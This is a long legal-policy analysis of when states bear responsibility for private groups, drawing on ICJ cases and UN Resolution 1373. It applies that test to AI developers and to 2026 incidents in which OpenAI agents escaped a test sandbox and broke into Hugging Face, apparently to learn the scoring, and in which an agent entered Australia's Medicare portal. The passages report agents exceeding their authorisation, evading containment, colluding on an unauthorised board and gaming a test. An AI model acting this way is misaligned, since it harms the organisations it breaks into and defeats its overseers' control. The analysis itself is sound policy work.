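The main drawback of profiles is that two of them often cannot be ranked. One state is plainly worse than another only if it is at least as bad on every measure and worse on at least one. Neither Iran nor Russia is plainly worse in the table, so anyone who wants to know which deserves the heavier penalty has to decide how much weight to give intent relative to harm. A single grade already includes that decision, usually unstated, while a profile leaves it to the reader. An official can then excuse an ally by stressing intent and condemn an enemy by stressing harm.

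Fixed rules can limit this. Interface proposes seven red flags, including injury, interference in politics and loss of control over an operation. It gives them equal weight and treats any one of them as a reason for a firm response, which prevents officials from excusing a death because the operation was otherwise careful. But one red flag justifies a firm response just as six do, and the rule alone does not determine how much harder to respond to an operation with six.

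A rough scale is enough for some decisions. Healey imagines a defender warning a general that an attack is probably state-ordered, so asking the host government for help would achieve nothing and would reveal what the defenders know. The defender only needs to know whether the government is likely to be on the attackers' side, and can judge that from the attack's approximate place on the spectrum long before anyone has settled how much blame the government deserves.

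## What each grade means in international law

A court deciding whether a state broke a rule usually starts from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, and its articles are not a treaty. But Chen, Coco and colleagues conclude in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) that the rules on attribution reflect customary law, which binds states even if they haven't signed a treaty.

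Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible if conduct, including a failure to act, is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations. A private group's violence can therefore make a state responsible in two ways. A court may attribute the violence itself to the state, as if the state's own soldiers had carried it out. Or the state may be responsible only for breaking a separate duty, by helping the group or failing to stop it. For example, the commission says that when private individuals seize an embassy, the host state is not responsible for the seizure as such, but it is responsible if it did not take all necessary steps to protect the embassy.

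### When the group's act becomes the state's

Whatever a state's organs do in an official capacity is the state's act, even if they disobey orders. In 1929 an arbitral commission held Mexico responsible for the death of a Frenchman named Caire. Two Mexican officers had tried to rob him and, when he didn't pay, took him to a barracks and shot him. The commission held Mexico responsible because the men had used their status and means as officers.

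The law is stricter than Byman, who counts an official's help as sponsorship only if the official acts for the country's leaders. In law, the ISI's dealings with jihadists were Pakistan's acts whether or not Musharraf controlled the agency, provided that its officers were acting in their official capacity. Provincial authorities are state organs too, so when the JUI-F spent Baluchistan's public money on its schools, that was also Pakistan's act, even if ministers in Islamabad did not want to know about it. The spending was unlawful only if it also broke a duty Pakistan owed under international law.

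A private group's act counts as the state's only if the group was acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when it committed the act. If Britain's account of Evil Corp is right, the espionage that Russian intelligence ordered was Russia's act, but the gang's extortion for its own profit was not. When a group goes beyond its instructions, the acts that exceed them are its own. But if the group was under the state's effective control, its acts are still the state's even if it ignored a particular order.

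The leading case on control is Nicaragua's claim against the United States, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided in 1986. The United States had backed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. The court found that American officials had largely financed, trained, armed and organised the main contra force, and had helped plan a number of its operations. The CIA had written a manual that advised the rebels to "neutralize" chosen targets such as judges. Nicaragua argued that the contras were mercenaries, so their murders and kidnappings were American acts.

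The court considered whether the contras depended on the United States so completely that they were in effect an American organ. The evidence suggested that they had in the early years, but the court could not establish how far Washington had used its resulting power over them. The contras also went on fighting after Congress stopped authorising military aid in October 1984. The United States could still have been responsible for the contras' crimes if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. The court held that even a decisive part in financing the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations did not prove this, because the contras could have committed the crimes without American control. It therefore held the contras responsible for the crimes and the United States responsible for its own conduct towards Nicaragua.

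The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower threshold. In 1999 its appeals judges had to decide whether Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, had committed his crimes in an international war, which depended on how far the authorities in Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. They required only "overall control", meaning that a state finances and equips an armed force and also helps plan and supervise its military operations. The contras would probably have met this test, since the ICJ accepted that Americans had helped plan some of their operations.

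The commission played down the conflict between the two judgments because the Yugoslav tribunal was trying individuals and had to classify a war, not decide whether a state was responsible. In 2007 the ICJ considered whether Serbia was responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica, and kept effective control as its test. It reasoned that overall control would make states responsible for too much conduct that was not their own.

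Effective control remains the majority view, according to Chen and colleagues, although a minority of lawyers prefer overall control for organised groups. Their best argument is that a state can plan a cyber operation so that its own part stays just below the effective control threshold. Overall control may one day become a special rule for such operations, but according to the report it is premature to say that it has. It would also cover fewer hackers than its supporters might hope, because the test applies to organised armed groups and many hackers belong to loose collectives. Under the present rule, harbouring, funding, equipping, encouraging or tolerating hackers is not enough to attribute their actions to a state. Some lawyers argue that other states' acceptance of the American attack on the Taliban in 2001 lowered the threshold for groups that a state harbours, but this remains disputed.

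International law does not attribute a company's acts to a state merely because the state owns the company or founded it, even by a special law. The International Law Commission cites a claim over property that an Iranian state oil company had seized. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct it. International law does attribute an act to the state if the state used its shares to bring it about, or if the company was exercising public powers.

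A state can also become responsible for a private act by adopting it afterwards. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and held its staff hostage. The ICJ ruled in 1980 that Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the embassy. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on Washington, and other Iranian authorities endorsed this policy. The court held that from that point the occupation was Iran's own act.

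Under Article 11, conduct becomes the state's act only if the state acknowledges it and adopts it as its own, and the commission warns that approval alone is normally not enough. Governments often applaud things they had no part in. A minister who congratulates hackers on an attack has therefore not made it the state's act. Iran's leaders went further when they decided to keep the hostages and used them as a bargaining tool.

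### Helping a group without controlling it

Article 16 is the rule on complicity, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). It applies to a state that knowingly helps another state to break the law, but does not cover help to private groups. A state that funds militants is therefore responsible only if its support breaks some other rule.

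The oldest such rule forbids a state to intervene in another's affairs. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 27 June 1986* (1986) found that the United States had broken it. The court based this finding on customary international law because eleven of the fifteen judges accepted that an American reservation excluded certain multilateral treaties from the case. This makes the finding more useful for other cases, since custom also binds states that never signed those treaties.

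The court also held that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, but that funding them alone was an unlawful intervention and not a use of force. Humanitarian aid was lawful only if it went to everyone in need, not just to the contras and their dependants. The distinction is similar to that between funding a movement's own clinic and funding a neutral hospital in the same town.

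A broader rule applies to terrorism. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)*, adopted on 28 September 2001 and binding on every UN member, orders all states to refrain from "any form of support, active or passive" to people or entities involved in terrorist acts. It also requires each state to forbid anyone in its territory to make money or services available for the benefit of people who commit terrorist acts, or of organisations they own or control, with no exception for money meant for welfare. A government that has paid since 2001 for the clinics of a movement that commits terrorist acts would probably be in breach, whether or not its grant freed money for weapons.

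Resolution 1373 does not define terrorism, so governments can agree on the duty it imposes and still disagree about which groups it covers. It also does not cover private threats other than terrorism. Most ransomware gangs, for example, want money, so more general rules apply to a state that shelters one.

### Letting others do it

In 1923 gunmen in Greece killed the head and several members of an international commission that was marking out the Greek–Albanian border. Jurists consulted by the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take "all reasonable measures" to prevent it and to catch and try the criminals. Lawyers now call this standard due diligence.

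The ICJ applied a related duty in its first case, Corfu Channel (1949). Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. It said that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights.

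That duty resembles Byman's definition of passive sponsorship. In the same case, the ICJ held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew what was happening there or shift the burden of proof. But because the victim cannot investigate inside another country, the court was willing to rely more freely on inference. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and its lookouts could have seen the mines being laid. Byman's proposal to put the burden on governments would go further than the court did.

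In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that a state must not acquiesce in organised activities on its territory that are directed towards terrorist acts in another state. The Security Council repeated this in Resolution 1373 and added more specific duties. A state must deny safe haven to those who finance, plan or commit terrorist acts, and prevent them from using its territory against other states. It must also stop terrorists from travelling by controlling its borders and the issue of travel documents. If Syrian officials knowingly gave papers to fighters on their way to Iraq in 2003, Syria broke this last duty as well as the ban on support.

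Lawyers usually read a duty to "prevent" terrorists from using a state's territory as requiring reasonable effort, not success. A state that is itself a victim of terrorism, such as Spain, therefore does not breach the duty merely by failing to stop them. The ICJ interpreted the duty to prevent genocide this way in 2007, although it said it was not laying down a rule for every duty of prevention. It held that the duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it. How much this requires depends on how far the state can influence the people likely to commit the crime.

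A state's support for a group can matter in law even if the state does not control the group. Serbia had financed and equipped the Bosnian Serb army, but the International Court of Justice did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia. The court still found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide, because its close ties to the army gave it an unusual ability to influence the killers and it had made no serious attempt to do so.

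The ICJ had also considered a government's claims of ignorance and incapacity in the Nicaragua case. The United States defended its support for the contras by alleging that Nicaragua was sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador. Nicaragua denied any such policy. It said its 530-kilometre border with Honduras ran mostly through mountains and jungle that no vehicle could reach, and that it had no modern detection equipment.

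The court found that weapons had passed through Nicaragua intermittently until early 1981, but that the evidence did not show the government was responsible. Honduras, El Salvador and the United States had together failed to stop the traffic, and the judges thought it unreasonable to demand more diligence from Nicaragua than those three had managed. Nicaragua had also acted when the United States gave it precise information in 1981. The United States later refused to supply more, saying that this would endanger its sources.

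The comparison with the neighbours is sensible, but it assumes that Nicaragua was trying as hard as they were, and there was evidence that it was not. Many people in Nicaragua, including members of its army, sympathised with the rebels, and in 1983 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives concluded "with certainty" that the arms passed through with the Sandinistas' permission and help. Nicaragua also promptly closed an airstrip when the Americans complained. The court took the speed of the closure as a strong sign that smugglers had been using the strip, but it also suggests that the government could find and stop at least some of the traffic when it wanted to.

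### Excuses that a court will hear

Under Article 3, a state cannot defend itself against an international claim by citing its own law, even if that law left the government no choice. In 1923 Germany told an earlier international court that its neutrality orders had obliged it to refuse a ship passage through the Kiel Canal. The judges held that the orders could not override the Treaty of Versailles, which guaranteed passage. In 1929 a claims commission held that a federal state is responsible for the acts of its member states even where the constitution gives the central government no control over them.

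If international law required the United States to stop Americans from financing the IRA, its constitution was no defence against a British claim. The United States could have made a better argument from international law, since human rights treaties also protect free speech and association. The choice of argument matters because those treaties allow exceptions and apply to both states. In Resolution 1373, the Security Council also called on states not to accept political motives as a ground for refusing to extradite terrorists. This request is not binding, but an American judge who refused an extradition on that ground today would be going against it.

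Weak states sometimes plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. Under the Centre for International Law's text, a state can't use this excuse if its own conduct brought the situation about. Greece, which had kept its police divided and ineffective, could hardly have relied on it. A government like Lebanon's in the early 1970s needs the excuse less, because a state that has made every reasonable effort has not broken a duty of due diligence.

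The law differs from Byman's definition on when fault begins. Under Article 14, a state breaks a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. A government that neglects its police for twenty years has not broken such a duty if no attack follows, though Byman could already call it a passive sponsor if it knew that a group was benefiting. Some duties in Resolution 1373 are stricter, because a state that knowingly allows terrorists a safe haven is in breach before they attack anyone.

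### The grades and their usual results

The table gives the usual result for each grade. Active sponsorship has two rows because the law distinguishes between groups the state controls and groups it only helps.

| Grade | Is the group's act the state's own? | Has the state broken a duty of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Active sponsorship, with instructions or effective control | Yes, for the operations concerned | Yes, if the act would be unlawful for a state |
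| Active sponsorship without control | No | Normally yes, by intervening or by supporting terrorism |
| Passive sponsorship | No | Normally yes, by failing to act with due diligence |
| Toleration short of sponsorship | No | Often no, but yes if the state knowingly acquiesces in preparations for terrorism that it could stop |
| Failure to stop, for want of means | No | Often no, if the state made a reasonable effort |
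| Failure to stop, for want of knowledge | No | No, unless the state should have known |

A state with any grade can become legally responsible for a group's act by adopting it as its own, as Iran did with the occupation of the US embassy in 1979. The legal meaning of toleration is the least settled. Byman's grade depends on how much the group gained, while a state's duty under the 1970 declaration depends on what the group was organising. A state breaks no duty under the declaration by letting exiles print a newspaper, but it does by knowingly letting three of them plan a bombing, even if they could have planned it just as well elsewhere.

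The legal results in the middle rows are most settled for terrorism. For cyber attacks, governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule or only good practice. It is also unclear whether extortion by a private gang is "contrary to the rights of other states" as the Corfu Channel judgment meant it, because that case concerned the rights of a state whose warships had been hit. These uncertainties make Russia's toleration of its ransomware gangs harder to challenge in court than to grade.

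Attribution also affects what the state owes. If the group's act is the state's own, the state has to make reparation for the harm the act caused. If the state only failed to prevent the act, the victim has to show that proper effort would have prevented it to get compensation. In 2007 the ICJ was not satisfied that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty, so it declared that Serbia had broken the law but awarded Bosnia no compensation for the deaths.

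## Complicity in what? The underlying wrong when the guest is an AI developer

A state can be complicit only in a wrong that somebody commits or prepares. When it shelters terrorists, the wrong is an attack on civilians. Governments disagree about which groups commit such attacks, but murder is a crime in all their legal systems. Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model is not a crime in the same way, and OpenAI, the Californian company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, openly and lawfully trains some of the most capable models in the world.

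Byman's conditions give an absurd result unless we first specify the wrong. The American government knows that OpenAI trains models, has the power to stop it and lets it continue. On those conditions alone, it would be a passive sponsor of OpenAI, just as Germany would be a passive sponsor of its car makers. Whether the government knew also depends on which wrong we choose. Officials in Washington almost certainly knew that OpenAI was building models with some skill at hacking, but nothing published shows that they knew, on 18 June 2026, that one of those models was inside an Australian government server.

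A critic of AI developers could name at least three wrongs: building a dangerous capability at all, breaking a limit that governments have agreed or the developer has announced, and harming another country. A government that acts against the capability itself may be in time to prevent harm, but many people will deny that anyone has done wrong. If it waits until harm occurs, people will widely agree that something is wrong, but it will be too late to prevent the harm.

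### Dangerous capability as such

Some people already regard building the most powerful AI systems as a wrong. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop such work by treaty. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Supporters of a ban concede that the law does not yet contain one, but they argue that developers are morally wrong to risk the lives of people who never agreed to it.

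Others deny that development is a wrong. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, an opinion piece, argues for punishing firms that cause real harm, including through recklessness or negligence, while leaving them free to innovate within laws announced beforehand. The American government's reviews of advanced models are voluntary, which implies a similar view. Even Australia, whose server the model broke into, does not seem to treat capability as the offence. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* reports that the government was considering criminal penalties for firms that fail to take reasonable measures against harm or that egregiously breach safety standards. A firm would not commit either offence just by training a powerful model.

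The principle behind the moral claim is sound. Suppose a company stored explosives so carelessly that it ran a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, an expected toll of a thousand deaths. Few people would call the company innocent because nothing had exploded yet. Most of the dispute about AI is over the probability. People who agree about the explosives can still disagree about OpenAI if one puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and another puts it at one in a billion.

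Byman counts a government as a passive sponsor even if it misjudges the danger, as long as it knows what the group is doing. That is reasonable when the group is raising money for gunmen, which is wrong at any scale. But if training a model is wrong only because it is dangerous, a government that sincerely believes the danger is negligible does not know of any wrong. It may still be to blame for not investigating the danger, but Byman's rule doesn't settle that.

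Defining the wrong this broadly would also implicate too many states. OpenAI attributes the worst incident of 2026 mainly to an internal research model, but says that its released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and that open-source models will soon have comparable abilities. Anyone can download an open-source model, so every country with a few good computers would then be a host. The same skills are also useful for defence, since a firm has to find the holes in its software before it can repair them.

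In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted a separate set of articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities that international law does not prohibit, such as running a chemical plant near a border. They require a state to authorise such activities in advance, assess the risk and notify the countries likely to be harmed. A state can breach these duties even if the plant itself is lawful. However, the articles cover only harm through "physical consequences", which would probably exclude the theft of a file, though perhaps not an attack that shut down a power station.

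### A broken limit

An agreed limit would avoid much of the dispute about how likely harm is, because a developer that exceeded it would be doing wrong whatever one thought of the danger. The grades of complicity would then work almost as well as they do for terrorism. Suppose two governments agreed that no firm on their soil would train a model above a certain size without foreign inspectors. If a firm did so in secret, its government would have failed to stop it. If officials found out and let the training continue, the government would be a passive sponsor. If they supplied the computers, it would be an active sponsor.

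The United States has signed no such treaty, and the limits it has discussed with developers are hard for outsiders to see. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House told a handful of firms it would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that officials let firms read the final document at a meeting but not photograph it, so the firms were relying on memory. A foreign government can't tell whether a project has broken a limit it isn't allowed to read, and because the scheme is voluntary, a firm that ignores it breaks no rule.

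Developers also set limits for themselves. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its task and its authorisation. OpenAI set that standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Releasing the model would have broken the standard, but OpenAI could also have lowered it shortly beforehand.

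Breaking a promise of this kind is a wrong that a state can share in only if somebody else is entitled to rely on the promise, for instance because a law refers to it or because the host government has vouched for it to other governments. Even if nobody is entitled to rely on it, an announced limit is evidence of what the firm considered dangerous, and makes it harder for the firm to claim later that nobody foresaw the harm.

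### Two intrusions in 2026

Countries need no new agreement to treat harm to another country as a wrong, at least when the harm is a computer break-in, because most already make it a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission. The best test cases involve AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser.

Hugging Face is a New York company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they got out, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to Hugging Face's own account, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets, which seemed to be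 connected with the test.

The fullest outside investigation is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack's main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored, though OpenAI (2026) first described it as a search for the test's answers.

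The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis. OpenAI chose the dates they covered and could withhold non-public information, but the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI's staff had handled the incident, so the evidence of what those staff knew, and when, comes mainly from the company.

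The intrusion in Australia happened earlier but became public later. On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from a health institute and then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

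Thinkable Review mentions some doubt about whether this was a hack or only a case of reading published information. OpenAI's email to the agency responsible removes most of that doubt. In it, OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files without an account or password and had created a test file on the server.

Of the two, only the Medicare intrusion is clearly a case of harm to another country. Hugging Face was an American victim of an American firm, so that attack is a matter for American courts before it is one between states. The United States, as the host state, may have been a victim too. On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations about its models' activity. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites newspaper reports that these included the US Departments of Commerce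 and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Governments do not usually want strangers in their systems, so this is some evidence that Washington was not a willing party. It does not prove much about toleration, since Saudi Arabia tolerated fundraising for people who later attacked it.

### What Washington knew

The dates come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Information Age.

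| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What the victim knew | What the American government knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet | Not applicable | No public evidence that it knew |
| 18 June | Nothing of the Medicare breach | Nothing | No public evidence that it knew |
| 11–13 July | Nothing of the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack, at the latest by 16 July | No public evidence that it knew |
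| 16 July | Not yet that its agents were responsible | Hugging Face knew of the attack but not the culprit | Hugging Face had told law enforcement of an attack by an unknown party |
| 20–21 July | Traced the attack to its agents and announced it | Hugging Face learned the culprit | The announcement was public |
| 23 July | Investigating | Investigating | The president's technology adviser had been told |
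| 11–12 August | Had found the Medicare breach | Australia knew nothing | No public date |
| 10–15 September | Emailed the Australian agency on the 10th | The agency read the email on the 11th and confirmed the weakness on the 15th | No public date |
| 23 September | Public | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | Public |

On 23 July, Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported, citing a White House official, that Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. The report does not say when the briefing took place. Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) reported the same day that the FBI had declined to comment.

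On this evidence the United States did not knowingly let either intrusion happen, even though it knew in general that models could hack. Albania was responsible in the Corfu Channel case because it must have known of the mines in that channel. Knowing that other countries manufacture mines would not have been enough.

The government cannot plead ignorance of the risk after 21 July, because anyone could read that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. Within days two members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to The Star's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). In August former officials warned that AI agents could unintentionally break into government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). These warnings were credible,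 so if a government must follow up credible warnings, it had to follow up these. Any charge of passive sponsorship would have to concern harm that came later, or what Washington did once it knew.

Washington may have learned only what OpenAI chose to tell it, which is the weak point in its position. According to Axios, the framework that the White House showed to firms in early August, about two weeks after the disclosure, contained no process for public incident reporting. Firms may still report to officials in private, but outsiders cannot check because the framework is secret.

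If OpenAI did tell Washington about the Medicare breach in August, American officials knew for weeks about a weakness in an ally's server, which is uncomfortably close to Albania's knowledge of the mines. If they heard nothing, the government had left itself dependent on a firm's goodwill when it could easily have required firms to report breaches. The case for blaming a state that chooses not to acquire the means to stop a group applies equally to a state that chooses not to acquire the means to find out what a group is doing.

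### Can a state sponsor an accident?

Nobody at OpenAI decided to break into an Australian health portal. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A government that helps terrorists has chosen to help people who intend to kill. If nobody has a harmful purpose, there seems to be none for the state to share.

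That is right about pure accidents. If a subsidised haulier's lorry skids on ice and kills someone across the border, the government that paid the subsidy has not sponsored the death. The attack on Hugging Face was not that kind of accident. OpenAI had deliberately removed the usual safeguards, for the respectable reason that it wanted to know how dangerous the models were. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, so many agents were working on problems that may have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI later concluded that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the safeguards in its public products can make such behaviour over a hundred times rarer.

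The most serious charge against OpenAI is that it had warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report amounts to an admission that it missed several and failed to act. OpenAI says in its defence that the leaders who dealt with an outage on 5 July did not know the significance of what another team had seen in late May. If so, the company was negligent, but if the people who restarted the tests knew that agents had already escaped, it was reckless. METR did not investigate what they knew, which makes a large difference to how much blame OpenAI deserves.

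A government can knowingly support carelessness. Suppose a quarry throws rocks over a border because its owner never measures the charges. A government that knows this and pays for the dynamite has chosen to support careless blasting, even if it didn't choose to break any particular window. The wrong in the OpenAI cases is better described in the same way, as testing or running powerful agents without adequate containment. OpenAI chose to do that, and a government could know of it, permit it or pay for it.

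If the wrong is inadequate containment, somebody has to say what is adequate, and that standard is a limit. A state can therefore sponsor harm that nobody intended only if the firm fell below a standard of care. Australia seems to be moving towards such a standard. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that the Australian government published 18 recommendations on 10 November, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour and a review of criminal law. Edison points out that prosecutors would have to show more than harm, for example that a company ignored identifiable warning signs.

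The missing purpose might instead lie with the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. On that view, the agents resemble a militant group, and OpenAI resembles a sponsor that supplied equipment and lost control. The comparison does not help OpenAI, because disobedience is a known risk of delegation. It also does not make the American government a sponsor, because the company stands between the government and the agents. Thinkable Review reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, refused to let OpenAI blame "a bunch of agents" and said that creators are liable for what they build.

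OpenAI's silence towards Australia was deliberate. It took about a month to report a breach it had already found, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then wrote to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Australia was responsible for some of the later delay, because the prime minister's office learned of the breach only nine days after the email arrived. A host government that knew of the breach and kept quiet would be complicit in the silence even if the break-in was an accident.

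### Who has blamed the host

Lawyers writing about these incidents have mostly asked whether OpenAI is liable and paid little attention to the United States. Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly broke in this way would be committing a US federal crime, and that the question becomes more complex when an agent does it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) stresses that for five days Hugging Face could not say who had attacked it. The general literature on states and AI is mostly about states that use AI themselves. Just Security, for instance, discusses the rule against using AI agents to undermine another state's sovereignty. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* does consider a state's responsibility for private actors, but in connection with military systems.

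Under the ordinary rules, the intrusion itself was fairly clearly not an American act, because nothing suggests that American officials instructed OpenAI or controlled its tests. Australia could claim that the United States failed in due diligence, but it would have to show that Washington knew or should have known of the danger before 18 June. A claim about the weeks of silence would be stronger if it emerged that OpenAI had told American officials. Australia would be better placed than a victim of ransomware in one respect, because the agent entered a government's own server rather than a private company's.

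Albanese made his public complaint to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to whom he expressed "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI later apologised and promised money and technical help, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *OpenAI извинилась за взлом сайтов правительства Австралии* (2026). This suggests that Canberra saw the wrong as the company's. But Australia depends on the United States for its defence and was already at odds with Washington over Australia's rules for technology firms, so it had reasons to be tactful whatever it thought.

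Schneier thinks that if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face, the result would have been an international crisis. According to Open Forum's *Running amok*, Hugging Face at first suspected a deliberate attack by an AI laboratory, presumably a Chinese one. Part of the difference in reaction would be fair, because a Chinese attack on a New York company would have crossed a border and OpenAI's did not. The Medicare breach, however, did cross a border. Calling the same breach state-backed if the model were Chinese would require evidence of what the Chinese government knew or did, and the firm's nationality is not evidence of either.

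## What governments now do for AI developers, and to them

A government that knew nothing of a break-in may still have paid for the developer's computers, bought its products or owned its shares. Those facts are usually easier to establish than what officials knew. A government's dealings with a developer fall into seven kinds: hosting it, giving it money or credit, promoting it abroad, buying from it, owning part of it, directing it (telling it what to build, release or permit) and restraining it (limiting what it may do).

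It also matters who receives the help. A great deal of public money for AI goes to chipmakers and data centres. That money may benefit every developer that uses the chips and data centres, but subsidising a chip factory is not in itself a decision to help OpenAI.

### American support

The United States hosts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the federal government does not require a licence to train a model. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed three orders on AI. One speeds up permits for large data centres and opens federal land to them, and another tells agencies to buy only language models that meet tests of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The third, Executive Order 14320, set up a programme to promote American AI abroad.

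The Commerce Department runs the export programme through its International Trade Administration (2025), which said that a group chaired by the Secretary of State would coordinate federal financing for the selected packages. The administration has since replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for "super intelligence". Under the agency's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), firms apply as a consortium that can supply hardware, data systems, models, security and applications together. The government then offers the package to foreign buyers. It may introduce the consortium to foreign officials, review its export licences sooner and refer it to federal lenders.

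The US Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Because several firms lead more than one consortium, there are only 19 lead firms, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, which adds that selection brings access to government support but not an export contract.

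The benefits match those in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), the press release that opened the competition in March. Under the call for proposals, designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan or even advocacy, so the benefits are weaker than they sound. Applicants could request further help, including loans, loan guarantees and equity investments, but the accounts of the November announcement mention no loan that a consortium has received. The government has confirmed the promotion, but whether any consortium has received money is unknown.

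The phrase "national champions" causes some confusion. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the government was about to give that title to more than two dozen American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The benefits it describes are those of the export programme, so the title may simply refer to the firms in the 33 consortia. But Stan, writing three days after the consortia became public, treats the title as still to be announced. The official call for proposals uses "National Champion Enterprises" for foreign firms that Commerce allows to supply the hardware or models in a package for their own country, so OpenAI and Anthropic, as American firms, could not be champions in that sense.

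The selection criteria are a better guide than the title to what the government supports. Commerce considers each proposal's contribution to American policy, its compliance with export controls, its cybersecurity and its likely users. The criteria do not mention how a developer tests or contains its own models, though the phrase "other risk-mitigation considerations" is broad enough to cover that. The government could easily have made good containment a condition of its help, since firms were already asking it for favours.

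Washington also promotes exports of the chips that developers depend on. In November 2026 it agreed to let Qatar buy "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced American semiconductors, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had invested in Anthropic in September 2025, so a foreign government can hold shares in a developer it neither hosts nor regulates.

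### Contracts and shares

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists these facts as undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI each won an agreement with the same maximum value that summer.

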